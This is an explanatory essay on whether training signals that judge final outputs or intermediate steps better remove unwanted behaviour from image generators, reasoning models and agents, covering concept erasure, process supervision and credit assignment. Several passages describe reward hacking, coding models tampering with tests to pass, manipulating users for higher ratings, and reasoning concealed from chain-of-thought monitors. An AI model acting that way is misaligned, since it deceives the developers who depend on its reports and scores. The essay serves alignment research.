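# Supervising Final Outputs or Intermediate Steps to Remove Unwanted Behaviour from AI Models

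## What is the difference between judging the result and judging the steps?

Many AI models produce their results in stages. An image generator starts from random noise and removes it a little at a time, a reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and an agent carries out a task through a series of actions on a computer. The whole sequence of steps, from input to result, is called the trajectory. When a model does something its developer does not want, such as copying a living artist's style or cheating on a coding test, the developer can train it further to stop. This training needs a signal, which is a score or target used to adjust the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour. The developer can compute the signal from the finished result alone or from the steps that led to it.

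### Three kinds of model that work in steps

A diffusion model makes an image by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. At each step, a neural network takes in the current noisy picture, the user's text prompt and the step number, and predicts which part of the picture is noise. The sampler, the program that runs the loop, removes some of that noise and feeds the slightly cleaner picture back into the same network. The usual notation counts down from x_T, the starting noise, to x_0, the finished image. Stable Diffusion, the open model edited in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023), does all this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) used 50 denoising steps per image, and *RL for Consistency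 Models* (2024) gives 50 or more as the usual setting. Some models need only a few, such as those studied in *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (2024). *Not All Steps Matter* (2026) cites evidence that the prompt's influence on the picture settles early, so that the first steps lay out the content and the later ones refine it.

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write out its working, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. The chain of thought is part of the model's computation. While the network computes a single token, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones, so a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only through the text, which the model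 writes and then takes as input. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) concludes that on sufficiently difficult tasks the chain of thought has to serve as working memory, and that by default people can read it.

An agent is a model that runs in a loop with an environment. The model takes an action, such as searching the web or editing a file, the environment returns a result, and the model chooses its next action with that result in its input. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, lists using tools, browsing the internet, running code and collaborating with other agents among the things current systems do. Many agents also write a chain of thought before each action, so the second and third settings overlap.

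Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by rewarding what it produces, and its terms apply to both image generators and reasoning models. At each step the model is in a state and takes an action, and its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. A reward is a number attached to a step, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. When Black and colleagues applied RL to image generation, they defined the state as the prompt, the step number and the current noisy picture, and the action as the next, slightly cleaner picture. In a reasoning model, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. Both kinds of model are trained in much the same way, by sampling many trajectories (sequences of states and actions), scoring them, and adjusting the weights to make the choices in high-scoring trajectories more probable.

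### Two kinds of signal

An outcome-level signal depends only on the finished result, such as the final image, the final answer or the end state of a task. A process-level signal depends on the intermediate steps. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) describes the difference in terms of the data the learner receives. With process supervision, the learner receives the states and actions with a reward after each action, (s₁, a₁, r₁, s₂, a₂, r₂, …). With outcome supervision, it receives the same states and actions but only one number R at the end, which in the paper's formal model is the sum of the hidden step rewards.

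| Setting | A step | Outcome-level signal | Process-level signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image generation | One denoising step | A classifier scores the finished image for the unwanted content | A loss corrects the network's noise prediction at individual denoising steps |
| Reasoning | A passage of the chain of thought | A program checks the final answer | A judge scores each passage, or penalises passages that show the unwanted behaviour |
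| Agents | One action | A check of the end state, such as whether the finished code passes its tests | A judge rates each command or edit |

Jia and colleagues define outcome supervision slightly more broadly. For language models, they include a single score for the overall quality of the chain of thought. Under the definition above, that score is process-level even if it is given only at the end, because it depends on the intermediate text. The difference matters for unwanted behaviour because only a judge who reads the reasoning can punish a model for what it writes there.

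RL usually judges the result. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and the many refinements of its method rely mainly on whether the final answer is correct. Similarly, in *GARDO* (2025), which trains image models, the only non-zero reward comes at the last denoising step. One reason is that judging the steps requires someone to mark every line of a solution by hand, or a lot of computing power to estimate each line's worth. For images, Black and colleagues point out in discussing a related technique that an ordinary classifier must be retrained on noisy images before it can usefully guide a half-finished one. Concept erasure, which changes an image model's weights so that it no longer produces a chosen object or style, often supervises the steps instead. Gandikota and colleagues, for instance, train on the model's noise predictions and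 need no judge of finished images.

Both kinds of signal are stand-ins for what the developer wants, and a model can score well on a stand-in for the wrong reasons. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) define reward hacking as achieving a high reward in a way the system's designer would not want if they understood it. For example, Black and colleagues wanted an image model to draw the right number of animals, so they had a second model describe each picture and rewarded a close match between the description and the prompt. The image model began writing the number into the picture. One sample has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles.

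### Three separate choices

"Outcome versus process" sounds like a single switch. In practice a developer makes at least three decisions, and papers often bundle them together.

Judging the result and judging the steps differ first in what the judge inspects, but this doesn't determine how detailed the feedback is. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares reward schemes on a small mathematical model. Its process reward is the proportion of correct steps in a solution, so the judge checks every step but gives one number for the whole response. The experiments also combine the process reward with a reward for the result, giving the process reward a weight of 90, 50 or 10 per cent.

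Rewarding only the final output also trains the steps that led to it. Black and colleagues score only the final image, but their update multiplies the gradient for every denoising step by that score, so all 50 steps change. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) does the same for text with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a reward model scores them. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Every token in an answer receives the result as its advantage, which sets how strongly training raises or lowers that token's probability. Suppose two of four answers score 1 and two score 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so every token in a good answer gets +1 and every token in a bad one gets −1, including tokens in sound reasoning. A developer who penalises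 only answers is therefore also training the chain of thought without having looked at it.

Training with step-level rewards can also reinforce parts of the output that were never scored. *DeepTool* (2026) trains a tool-using model by scoring each action but deliberately not the thought before it. The update still applies to the thought and action together as one sequence, so thoughts that tend to precede good actions become more likely, whatever they contain.

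The last decision is how many later rewards count towards a step's credit, which is called the credit horizon. In ordinary RL, a step gets credit for its own reward and for later rewards, sometimes discounted by distance. When *DeepSeekMath* uses step-by-step rewards, each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for all the steps that end at or after it. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) restates this rule as the standard one for GRPO. So even when each step has its own reward, a step can still get credit for rewards through to the end of the episode. Farquhar and colleagues cut the horizon to a single step, so an action earns credit only for its own score.

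*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores by taking a minimum instead of a sum: every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and the steps after it get nothing. An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. A model writes a three-step solution with a wrong answer, and a judge scores the steps +1, −2 and +0.5. Leaving aside the baselines that real algorithms subtract, the rules put the following training pressure on each step.

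| Rule for credit | Step 1 (judged +1) | Step 2 (judged −2) | Step 3 (judged +0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, spread over all steps | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Step scores, summed to the end | −0.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Step scores, minimum | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Each step's own score only | +1 | −2 | +0.5 |

The judge scored the first step well, but three of the four rules still make it less likely. The lower three rows use the same step judgments. Cheng and colleagues saw the practical effects of the choice of rule when training models for mathematics. With summed scores, the models drifted towards writing high-scoring "thinking" steps without ever solving the problem, and training collapsed almost at once. With the minimum score, training on step scores reached accuracy comparable to training on verified final answers. They measured mathematical accuracy, so this is not evidence about removing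 unwanted behaviour, but it does mean that a failure of "process supervision" may be due to how the step scores were combined.

Farquhar and colleagues gave exactly the same supervision to the short-horizon and ordinary agents in their experiments, so they were comparing two credit horizons. Their results bear on how to use step-level rewards, and only indirectly on whether to judge steps or results.

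### What a step is

The three settings use the same terms, but their steps are different kinds of things. The next denoising step overwrites a half-denoised image, users normally never see it, and it has an effect only through the final image. If it is heading towards unwanted content, later steps can in principle still steer it away.

A model uses its chain of thought to reach an answer, and a human or automated reader uses the same text to find out what the model is doing. Monitorability is how well that reader can succeed. Training that changes the text may change the underlying behaviour, or it may change only the evidence. The second case leaves concealed reasoning, where the chain of thought no longer shows something the model still does. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* notes that even when a task forces some reasoning into the text, other relevant reasoning may stay out of it. The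 amount of reasoning that has to appear is also shrinking. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models which predict text better in their initial training also reason better without writing anything down, and that RL can increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, but expects more capable models to be harder to monitor this way.

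An agent's action, such as sending an email or deleting a file, may have effects that later steps can't undo. An action can also affect how a judge scores the rest of the trajectory. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' environments, a model first writes test cases for a programming problem and then writes code that is graded on those tests. Tests that are correct but far too easy look harmless when the model writes them, but they make it easier for its code to score well in the next step.

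The size of a step is a design decision. Farquhar and colleagues end a step wherever the model receives a reward or a response from its environment, so one step can include a long chain of thought and the action that follows it. In *DeepSeekMath*, a single response contains many steps. "Step-level" training may therefore involve judging very different amounts of behaviour at a time in different papers.

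### Suppression and removal

Training has suppressed an unwanted behaviour if the behaviour no longer appears under ordinary use. The model may still be able to produce it, and any such ability that remains in the weights is called a residual capability. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods that make language models forget, sorts these methods by intention. Removal-intended methods aim to eliminate the model's internal knowledge. Suppression-intended methods restrict the output so that the model behaves as if it had forgotten, though the knowledge may still be there. The survey also reviews findings that many removal-intended methods may in practice work like suppression.

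We can't tell from a single image whether an edit to a diffusion model removed a concept or only steered the model away from it. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) describes both mechanisms. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit redirects the path from prompt to image and leaves the model's knowledge of the concept, such as dogs, largely intact. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes images of dogs themselves improbable, whatever route the model takes. Both would lead the model to answer "image of a dog" with a coherent picture of something else, because diffusion models produce coherent pictures even from nonsense prompts.

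Removal also has a stricter meaning, which fits behaviour poorly. It means training a new model from scratch without the offending data, which *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes as the so-called gold standard. This works for discrete items in a training set, but it cannot target a general pattern that the model has learned across many items. It also does little to guarantee what the model will output, since a model that has never seen a copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still draw something like him. Retraining is even harder to apply to a habit such as cheating on tests, because nobody can list the training examples that would have to be removed. Researchers therefore have no model trained without those examples to compare against, and must infer removal from failed attempts to bring the behaviour back.

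A training signal can be judged by how robustly it removes a behaviour and by how much of the underlying capability remains. Removal is robust if the behaviour stays away when users phrase things differently, when someone attacks the model on purpose, or when a developer trains it further. A successful attack shows that the removal was not robust and that some capability remains, but a failed attack shows much less, because a model can withstand every attack anyone has tried and still have the capability. Few studies train the same model against the same behaviour with both outcome-level and process-level signals, so it is hard to tell from the literature which does better on either measure. Much of the evidence is indirect, from experiments that used only one kind of signal or that also changed the credit horizon.

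## Is feedback on every step a better training signal in general?

The first direct comparisons of feedback on final answers and feedback on each step were in mathematics, where researchers wanted models to make fewer mistakes. Maths problems suit the comparison because a program can check the answer and a person can check the working. The researchers were not trying to remove an unwanted behaviour, but later work on step-by-step feedback builds on their experiments.

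### Right answers from faulty reasoning

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. In the process-based version, the model learned to imitate the dataset's full worked solutions. In the outcome-based version, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem. The researchers kept those that ended in the right number, regardless of the quality of the reasoning, and trained the model on them before starting another round.

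The researchers measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of test problems that the model gets wrong. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found at least one wrong step. At test time, each model generated 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model (a second model trained to score solutions) picked one.

| Training | How one solution was picked | Final-answer error | Trace error |
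|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| RL on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating worked solutions | Reward model trained on answer labels | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| RL on final answers | Reward model trained on answer labels | 16.6% | 12.4% |

The two kinds of training gave similar answers, but the outcome-trained model more often reached them by faulty reasoning. In one example, a character uses six face masks a day and the question asks how many he uses every two days. The model doubles six to get the correct answer, 12, but justifies the doubling with "there are 2 days in a day". However, outcome feedback needed far less human-provided text, with one to four tokens per question compared with hundreds for a worked solution.

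The size of the gap in trace error is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. With majority voting, the outcome-trained model's trace error is 7.9% if both raters must agree that a step is wrong and 31.7% if one is enough. For the imitating model, the corresponding figures are 4.8% and 18.0%. The models also differed in more than the training signal, since one learned from human writing and the other from its own.

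Two further models are more closely matched. Both started from the imitating model and then went through RL against a reward model, which had learned from labels on final answers in one case and from human labels on steps in the other. The model trained with final-answer labels had a trace error of 3.4% and a final-answer error of 12.7%, compared with 3.8% and 12.9% for the model trained with step labels, so the kind of label made almost no difference.

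Uesato and colleagues trace this to what the reward model learns. It was trained only on whether the final answer was right, but its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time and its own answer labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that the model can spot a bad step more easily than it can work out the answer. Because its score depends on the working, the reward model provides a process-level signal without being trained on step labels. When the researchers used it instead of a plain answer check to train a model that had not been trained on the worked solutions, trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

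### Choosing among finished solutions

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI returned to the question with harder mathematics problems, from the MATH dataset, and many more step labels. They used models built on GPT-4 and hired people to mark each step of the model's solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

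They used these labels to train a reward model, not the model that solves the problems. A fixed model wrote many solutions to each problem, the reward model ranked them, and a program checked the final answer of the top-ranked one. The experiment therefore measures how well each kind of supervision trains a reward model to pick a correct solution. It doesn't show what would happen if a solver were trained on the reward model's scores. This matters because the way training combines step scores can make it fail, as it did for Cheng and colleagues.

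The process-supervised reward model scores a solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step is correct. When it chose among 1,860 solutions per problem, its choices were correct for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It beat the outcome-supervised reward model and majority voting at every number of candidate solutions tested, and its lead grew as that number increased. On recent school and competition exams in maths and science, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-supervised model and 61.3% for majority voting.

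A larger pool of candidates is also more likely to include wrong solutions that the judging model scores highly. On the easiest fifth of the MATH problems, the outcome-supervised model's choices became slightly worse as the pool grew, because it picked more of these solutions. The process-supervised model's choices did not show this decline on the same pool, but it still missed some errors. In one published example, it accepted a probability solution that counted 5 favourable cases where there were 10.

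These large models are a poor test of the two signals because their training data differed. Lightman and colleagues deliberately showed their labellers convincing solutions with wrong answers, so only about 14% of the solutions in the step-labelled data reached the correct answer. The outcome-supervised model was trained on a separate set of solutions ten times larger. For a fair comparison, they trained small reward models on identical solutions and changed only the labels. Human labelling would have been too expensive, so the large process-supervised model labelled the steps instead.

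| Label | What the labeller inspected | What the small reward model received |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check | The final answer | One label per solution |
| Overall verdict | Every step | One label per solution, "correct" only if every step passed |
| Step labels | Every step | A label for each step up to the first mistake |

Step labels worked best at every dataset size, followed by the overall verdict and then the answer check. The two outcome baselines differ because an answer check rewards false positives, which are solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. The overall verdict rejects those solutions if the large model detects the mistake. Lightman and colleagues consider the overall verdict the more relevant baseline because they think MATH exaggerates the problem of false positives, but they leave the choice to the reader.

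Replacing the answer check with the overall verdict helped, and so did replacing the overall verdict with step labels. The first change alters what the labeller inspects, while the second only makes the feedback more detailed. A process-level signal therefore had an advantage here even when the reward model received it as a single number.

The researchers argue that detailed feedback helps because it solves a credit-assignment problem. Most solutions to a hard problem contain an error, so a label that only marks a solution as wrong provides little information. A label that marks the first mistake shows where the error is and confirms that the earlier steps are correct. They suggest that scale explains why their result differs from the earlier tie on GSM8K. In their data, a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and process supervision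 performs better when the amounts are equal.

They also describe process supervision as having a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the method they consider safer also performed better. However, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* says it is unknown how broadly the results will generalise beyond maths.

### Is outcome feedback harder to learn from?

If step labels work better in experiments, the reason could be that a single number at the end carries too little information, or that existing algorithms use it badly. Jia and colleagues studied this question mathematically for offline learning, where the learner must learn from a fixed set of trajectories.

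The answer depends on coverage, which is how well the data represent the behaviour that the learner might adopt. Suppose a task has ten steps, with two possible actions at each, and the state is the step number. The data come from choosing actions at random, and the learner wants to evaluate a policy that always picks the left-hand action. The policy picks that action twice as often as random choice does at each step, so the coverage ratio for individual actions is 2. Ten left-hand actions in a row appear in one trajectory in 1,024 on average, so the ratio for whole trajectories is 1,024. Outcome feedback applies to whole trajectories, so researchers had expected it to need data in proportion to the larger ratio.

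Jia and colleagues prove that the smaller ratio is enough. Their method looks for a set of step rewards whose sums best fit the observed final rewards, then passes these estimates to any algorithm that expects step rewards. With n trajectories of H steps, the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most of the order of

√(H³ · C · log(|R|/δ) / n),

where C is the coverage ratio for individual actions, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the permitted chance of failure. In plain words, outcome feedback may need more data than step feedback by a factor that grows as a power of the number of steps, but it does not need exponentially more.

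This is surprising because errors can cancel. An estimate that is too high at one step and too low at the next still gives the right total. The proof uses the fact that different trajectories pass through the same state. If the errors before that state varied between trajectories, the errors after it could not cancel all of them, since what happens next depends only on the state, and the totals would fit the data badly. An error can remain if it moves the same amount from an early step to a later one on every trajectory, but it doesn't change the ranking of policies. The theorem therefore guarantees a good policy, but not that the learner has correctly identified which step was to blame.

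The guarantee is weaker than it looks for language models, because the state includes all the text so far, and once two solutions diverge they never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues note that coverage of individual actions then essentially reduces to coverage of whole trajectories. The bound still applies, but its ratio may be enormous.

When a learner gathers its own data, outcome feedback can be nearly as good as step feedback or far worse, even when both describe the same goal. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns from outcomes alone with a manageable amount of data, as long as some single distribution of states and actions covers everything the candidate policies might do. The paper also constructs a two-step problem where outcome feedback needs a number of samples exponential in d, the dimension of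 the reward function. With step rewards, known algorithms need only about d²/ε² rounds to come within ε of the best policy.

### When step rewards change the goal

In practice, feedback on steps and feedback on final outputs often reward different goals. A judge who scores steps has to guess how much each one will help, and a model that maximises those scores may end up with a worse result. *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) states exactly when this cannot happen.

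At any point in a task, an action is outcome-optimal if it keeps the best possible expected final result achievable. It is process-optimal if it leads to the highest total of step rewards, with later rewards discounted as in training. Their Proposition 5.1 states that maximising step rewards is certain to preserve the best final outcome if and only if every process-optimal action is also outcome-optimal, or A*_step(h) ⊆ A*_outcome(h), at every history h the model may face. The step rewards need not equal the outcome reward, but an action that isn't outcome-optimal must never lead to the highest total, even in a tie.

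A hypothetical example shows how the condition can fail. An agent has two steps to repair a program. It can start by hiding the error message, which looks like quick progress, or by reproducing the bug, which looks like no progress. The discount β sets how much the second step's score counts towards the first action.

| First action | Score now | Best score next | Total at β = 0 | Total at β = 0.5 | Total at β = 1 | Best chance of a working program |
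|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the message | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Reproduce the bug | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 1.1 | 90% |

When β is below 0.75, hiding the message gets more reward than the better repair, so training on step rewards steers the agent away from the better repair. Above 0.75, the better repair gets more reward. But a longer credit horizon doesn't always fix the problem. If the judge gave 0.4 instead of 0.1 to the step after hiding the message, hiding it would get more reward even at β = 1, with a total of 1.2.

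Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern in trained models. In their task, an agent must identify a hidden target and can first pay to consult tools that give unreliable evidence. The task is small enough for them to calculate the best policy exactly. Training on the final outcome produced behaviour close to that policy, while training on immediate progress produced a short-sighted agent that valued only the next piece of evidence. When they lengthened the credit horizon, the agent's choices shifted towards the best policy, and violations of the condition disappeared at a discount between 0.90 and 0.95. The contrast between outcome rewards and immediate step rewards also appeared in a small pretrained language model that read the tools' descriptions in ordinary English. The study compares the two signals directly, but on small, artificial tasks with handwritten step scores.

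Some step rewards are designed to always satisfy the condition. Potential-based shaping rewards each step for the change in some measure of progress, adjusted for the discount. When these rewards are added up, the intermediate values cancel, so the total bonus depends only on where the agent started and no route gains an advantage. Wu and colleagues trained on step rewards of this type and got behaviour close to the best policy.

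Jia and colleagues prove a related result about step scores that developers estimate by running a task to the end many times from each step. An action's advantage is how much it improves the expected result over the policy's average from that state. If the scores are advantages, the policy that maximises the total score is still the best policy. If they are the expected results themselves, that policy can fall short of the best by at least a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 1, because adding up expected results counts the same future reward repeatedly. For example, a reward at the tenth step is counted in ten scores.

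### Learning to find faulty steps from verdicts alone

The reward models of Uesato and colleagues learned to check steps as a side effect of training on answer labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) turns this side effect into a training method. A language model acting as a judge reads someone else's solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step and then predicts whether the solution's answer is correct. It receives a reward of 1 if the prediction is right and 0 otherwise, and its step labels are not rewarded directly. Training uses GRPO, so every token in the judge's response, including the step labels, shares the credit for the prediction.

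With 3,200 labelled solutions, the judges became much better at finding the first faulty step in a piece of mathematics. On ProcessBench, which tests this skill, one 4-billion-parameter model's F1 score, which combines success on faulty and sound solutions, rose from 60.3 to 85.2. A related model that reasons less before answering rose from 63.8 to 77.7. The improvement depended on written reasoning, and was only 0.7 points when the judge had to output its labels directly.

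Gains on agent tasks were smaller. Across three models, the average share of trajectories in which the judge located the first error rose by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, from starting values of 42 to 44%. Changes on individual task sets ranged from a fall of 3.2 points to a rise of 17.2.

Fan and colleagues explain the difference by how tightly steps and results are coupled. In mathematics, judging the answer usually means checking the derivation, so a judge that checks more carefully earns more reward. An agent may fail because it left out an action, gathered too little evidence or explored unproductively, and then no visible step is clearly wrong. They put the argument in terms of information:

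I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R).

The left-hand side measures how much information the judge's written reasoning Z adds about the correctness of the steps, Y, beyond what the model's initial reading R already contains. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the verdict D after that initial reading. The second grows as the judge's error rate P_e rises from zero towards one half, and the last is the uncertainty about the verdict that remains when the correctness of every step is known. This last term is small in mathematics but larger on agent tasks, so the bound is weaker there.

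A judge can also learn a shortcut. Rewarding correct verdicts taught one weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to recognise bad solutions without identifying their errors. It quickly improved at predicting whether solutions were right, but its ability to locate errors peaked early and then declined.

Outcome training taught a judge to check steps when it was rewarded for checking, but this finding doesn't extend to models that solve problems. Fan and colleagues took the model that scored 63.8 at finding faulty steps and trained it to solve maths problems, with a reward for correct final answers. Its score for finding faulty steps slipped to 62.8.

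### From wrong steps to unwanted ones

A wrong step in a proof usually lowers the chance of a correct answer, so even feedback on the final answer alone tends to discourage wrong steps. Uesato and colleagues expected mathematics to be unusual in this respect. They point out that in other domains, undesirable behaviour can help produce a highly rated outcome, as when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting greater satisfaction.

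Rewarding only final results can make one kind of bad behaviour rarer and another more common, as two examples with invented numbers show. Suppose half of a model's solutions contain a particular error, and 10% of those reach the right answer, compared with 80% of the rest. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is 0.45. The flawed solutions average 0.35 below that, so training makes them rarer. Now suppose half of a coding model's attempts tamper with the tests, and 95% of those pass, compared with 60% of honest attempts. The average reward is 0.775, and attempts that tamper average 0.175 above it, so training makes tampering more common.

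The theoretical results also assume that the outcome reward measures what the developer wants. Jia and colleagues compare feedback on the same goal at two levels of detail. If the final score contains no penalty for tampering, a model cannot learn from any amount of outcome data that the developer objects to it. Wu and colleagues aim to preserve the best-scoring outcome. When tampering is the surest way to reach that outcome, step rewards that meet their condition also preserve the tampering, so a developer who wants to remove it needs step rewards that violate the condition.

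Learning to find faults from outcome labels has the same problem. A judge rewarded for predicting whether the tests will pass isn't rewarded for marking tampering as a fault, and might well learn to treat it as a good sign. It would need labels from someone who had inspected how the result was produced.

The case for inspecting steps carries over from mathematics to tampering. Human raters found faulty reasoning behind correct answers, and the small reward models did better with labels from a judge that had read the working. A judge that reads the steps can likewise catch tampering behind a passing test, if it recognises the tampering. But the model has more to gain from tampering that the judge misses, because it keeps the outcome reward and avoids the penalty, whereas a missed mathematical error still tends to spoil the answer. Training can therefore favour reward hacking that the judge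 doesn't recognise, or concealed reasoning that keeps the tampering out of the text.

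## How is an unwanted concept trained out of an image model?

Training an image generator's individual steps requires a target that a computer can supply. People can mark the faulty line in a maths solution, but they can't look at a half-denoised picture and write down what the noise prediction should have been. Gandikota and colleagues took this target from the model itself, and later papers on concept erasure routinely use their method as a baseline.

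### Correcting the noise prediction

Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the name of the concept. It uses two copies of the model: the original, with frozen weights θ*, and an edited copy, with weights θ that training changes. Both copies can predict the noise in a half-denoised picture x_t at step t, either with a prompt c, such as "Van Gogh", or with no prompt. Training moves the edited copy's prediction for the concept towards a target built from the frozen copy's predictions:

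ε_θ(x_t, c, t) ← ε_θ*(x_t, t) − η [ε_θ*(x_t, c, t) − ε_θ*(x_t, t)].

Here ε is a noise prediction, and ε_θ*(x_t, t) is the frozen copy's prediction without a prompt. The bracket is how much adding the concept's name changes that prediction, and η (eta) sets how strongly training pushes against this change. The loss is the squared distance between the edited copy's prediction and the target.

A noise prediction consists of thousands of numbers. If the frozen copy predicts 0.5 for one of them without a prompt and 0.7 with "Van Gogh", the name adds 0.2. With η = 1, the target is then 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The edited copy starts identical to the frozen one, so it predicts 0.7 with "Van Gogh". Its squared error is (0.7 − 0.3)² = 0.16, and the update moves its prediction down towards 0.3. With η = 3, the target would be 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 = −0.1.

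The change has a larger effect during image generation because samplers amplify the prompt's influence. In classifier-free guidance, the sampler takes the model's prediction without a prompt and adds the difference the prompt makes, multiplied by a factor such as 7.5. The original model's number becomes 0.5 + 7.5 × 0.2 = 2.0. If the edited copy predicts 0.3 with the prompt and still predicts 0.5 without it, its number becomes 0.5 − 7.5 × 0.2 = −1.0. The words "Van Gogh" now push the image away from the style as strongly as they used to push it towards the style.

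The rule comes from a goal for finished images, P_θ(x) ∝ P_θ*(x) / P_θ*(c|x)^η, which makes an image x less likely the more clearly it shows the concept c. Gandikota and colleagues rewrite this goal in terms of noise predictions and apply it at every noise level, so training supervises the intermediate steps.

Each of the 1,000 training updates uses one picture. The edited copy produces it from random noise, with the concept's name as the prompt, and stops partway. The frozen copy then makes its two predictions for that picture. At the start, the edited copy still produces Van Gogh's style, so the unfinished pictures are developing towards it. As training moves the copy away from that style, fewer of the pictures should already contain it. Training never uses pictures that the model produces from a different prompt.

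Correcting the model on some prompts also partly corrects it on others, because all prompts share the same weights. Erasing paraphrases such as "Famous Tower in Paris" reduced the number of images showing the Eiffel Tower from 79 to an average of 38 out of 100, even though the test prompts named the tower directly.

The choice of which weights to train also affects how far the correction spreads. To remove an artist's style, Gandikota and colleagues tune only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture, so the edit has little effect when the prompt doesn't name the artist. To remove nudity, they tune the other layers, because the model can draw nudity for prompts that never mention it.

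One test of nudity removal used I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. A detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from the original model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and in 134 from the edited model. It still found them in 417 images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered explicit images out of its training data.

Increasing η, the strength of the edit, removes more of the concept but does more damage. With η = 1, ESD erased 83% of nudity cases and reduced a classifier's accuracy on generated images of ten ordinary object classes by 7%. With η = 10, it erased 92% and reduced that accuracy by 34%. ESD also sometimes removes only the most distinctive part of a concept. After it was used to erase "church", a classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of 500 images, down from 73.8%. The edited model tended to omit details such as crosses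 but still generate the building.

### Protecting the early steps

ESD applies the same push at every denoising step. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Set You Straight* that this needlessly damages the early steps, which set the picture's layout. They first tested the idea without any training, by letting the prompt guide the picture as usual and then reversing its influence partway through 50 steps, numbered downwards from 50. Reversing at step 45 ruined the image's structure, while reversing at step 25 changed only fine details. Reversing at step 35 let them change a person's occupation, gender or age and still get a natural picture.

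Their training method, ANT, builds this switch into the weights. With the same invented numbers as before and η = 1, the targets are as follows.

| Stage of denoising | Target with the concept's name | Target without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.7, as in the original model | 0.5, as in the original model |
| Late | 0.3, pushed away from the concept | 0.5, as in the original model |

Each update samples one early step and one late step. Training includes targets without a prompt because the model's prediction without a prompt acts as a general direction for all images, and changing it can affect many other concepts.

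Li and colleagues tested what each part of the loss contributes by erasing 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 at once. They then used a face classifier to check whether generated portraits of the erased celebrities, and of 100 others that the model was supposed to keep, were still recognisable.

| Training loss | Erased celebrities recognised | Kept celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 96.5% | 93.9% |
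| Push away at all steps | 1.9% | 77.9% |
| Push away at late steps only | 3.1% | 80.9% |
| Push away late, hold early predictions with the name | 9.1% | 85.5% |
| All four targets | 4.3% | 88.1% |

Leaving the early steps out of the loss helped only slightly. The researchers suspect this is because the same weights make the predictions at every step, so correcting the late steps also changes the early ones. To protect the early steps, ANT has to train on them with a target that preserves their original predictions. This direct comparison of two ways to use process-level signals shows that choosing which steps to correct doesn't confine the effect to those steps.

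Timing explains little of ANT's best result. On I2P, Li and colleagues counted 743 exposed body parts for the original model, 123 for ESD and 23 for ANT. But ANT also trains only the weights most involved in the concept, which it identifies as those with large gradients under every one of the many prompts and random seeds tested. When the researchers applied the same loss to the whole denoising network, the count was 295, which is worse than ESD. When they selected weights using a single prompt and seed, it was 323.

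*TRACE* (Carter, 2025) combines a similar late-step loss with a direct edit to the cross-attention layers that makes the concept's word act like a neutral word. A proof shows that a perfect edit gives the same images as replacing the concept's word with the neutral word in the prompt, but the proof covers only prompts that contain the concept's word.

### Scoring the finished image

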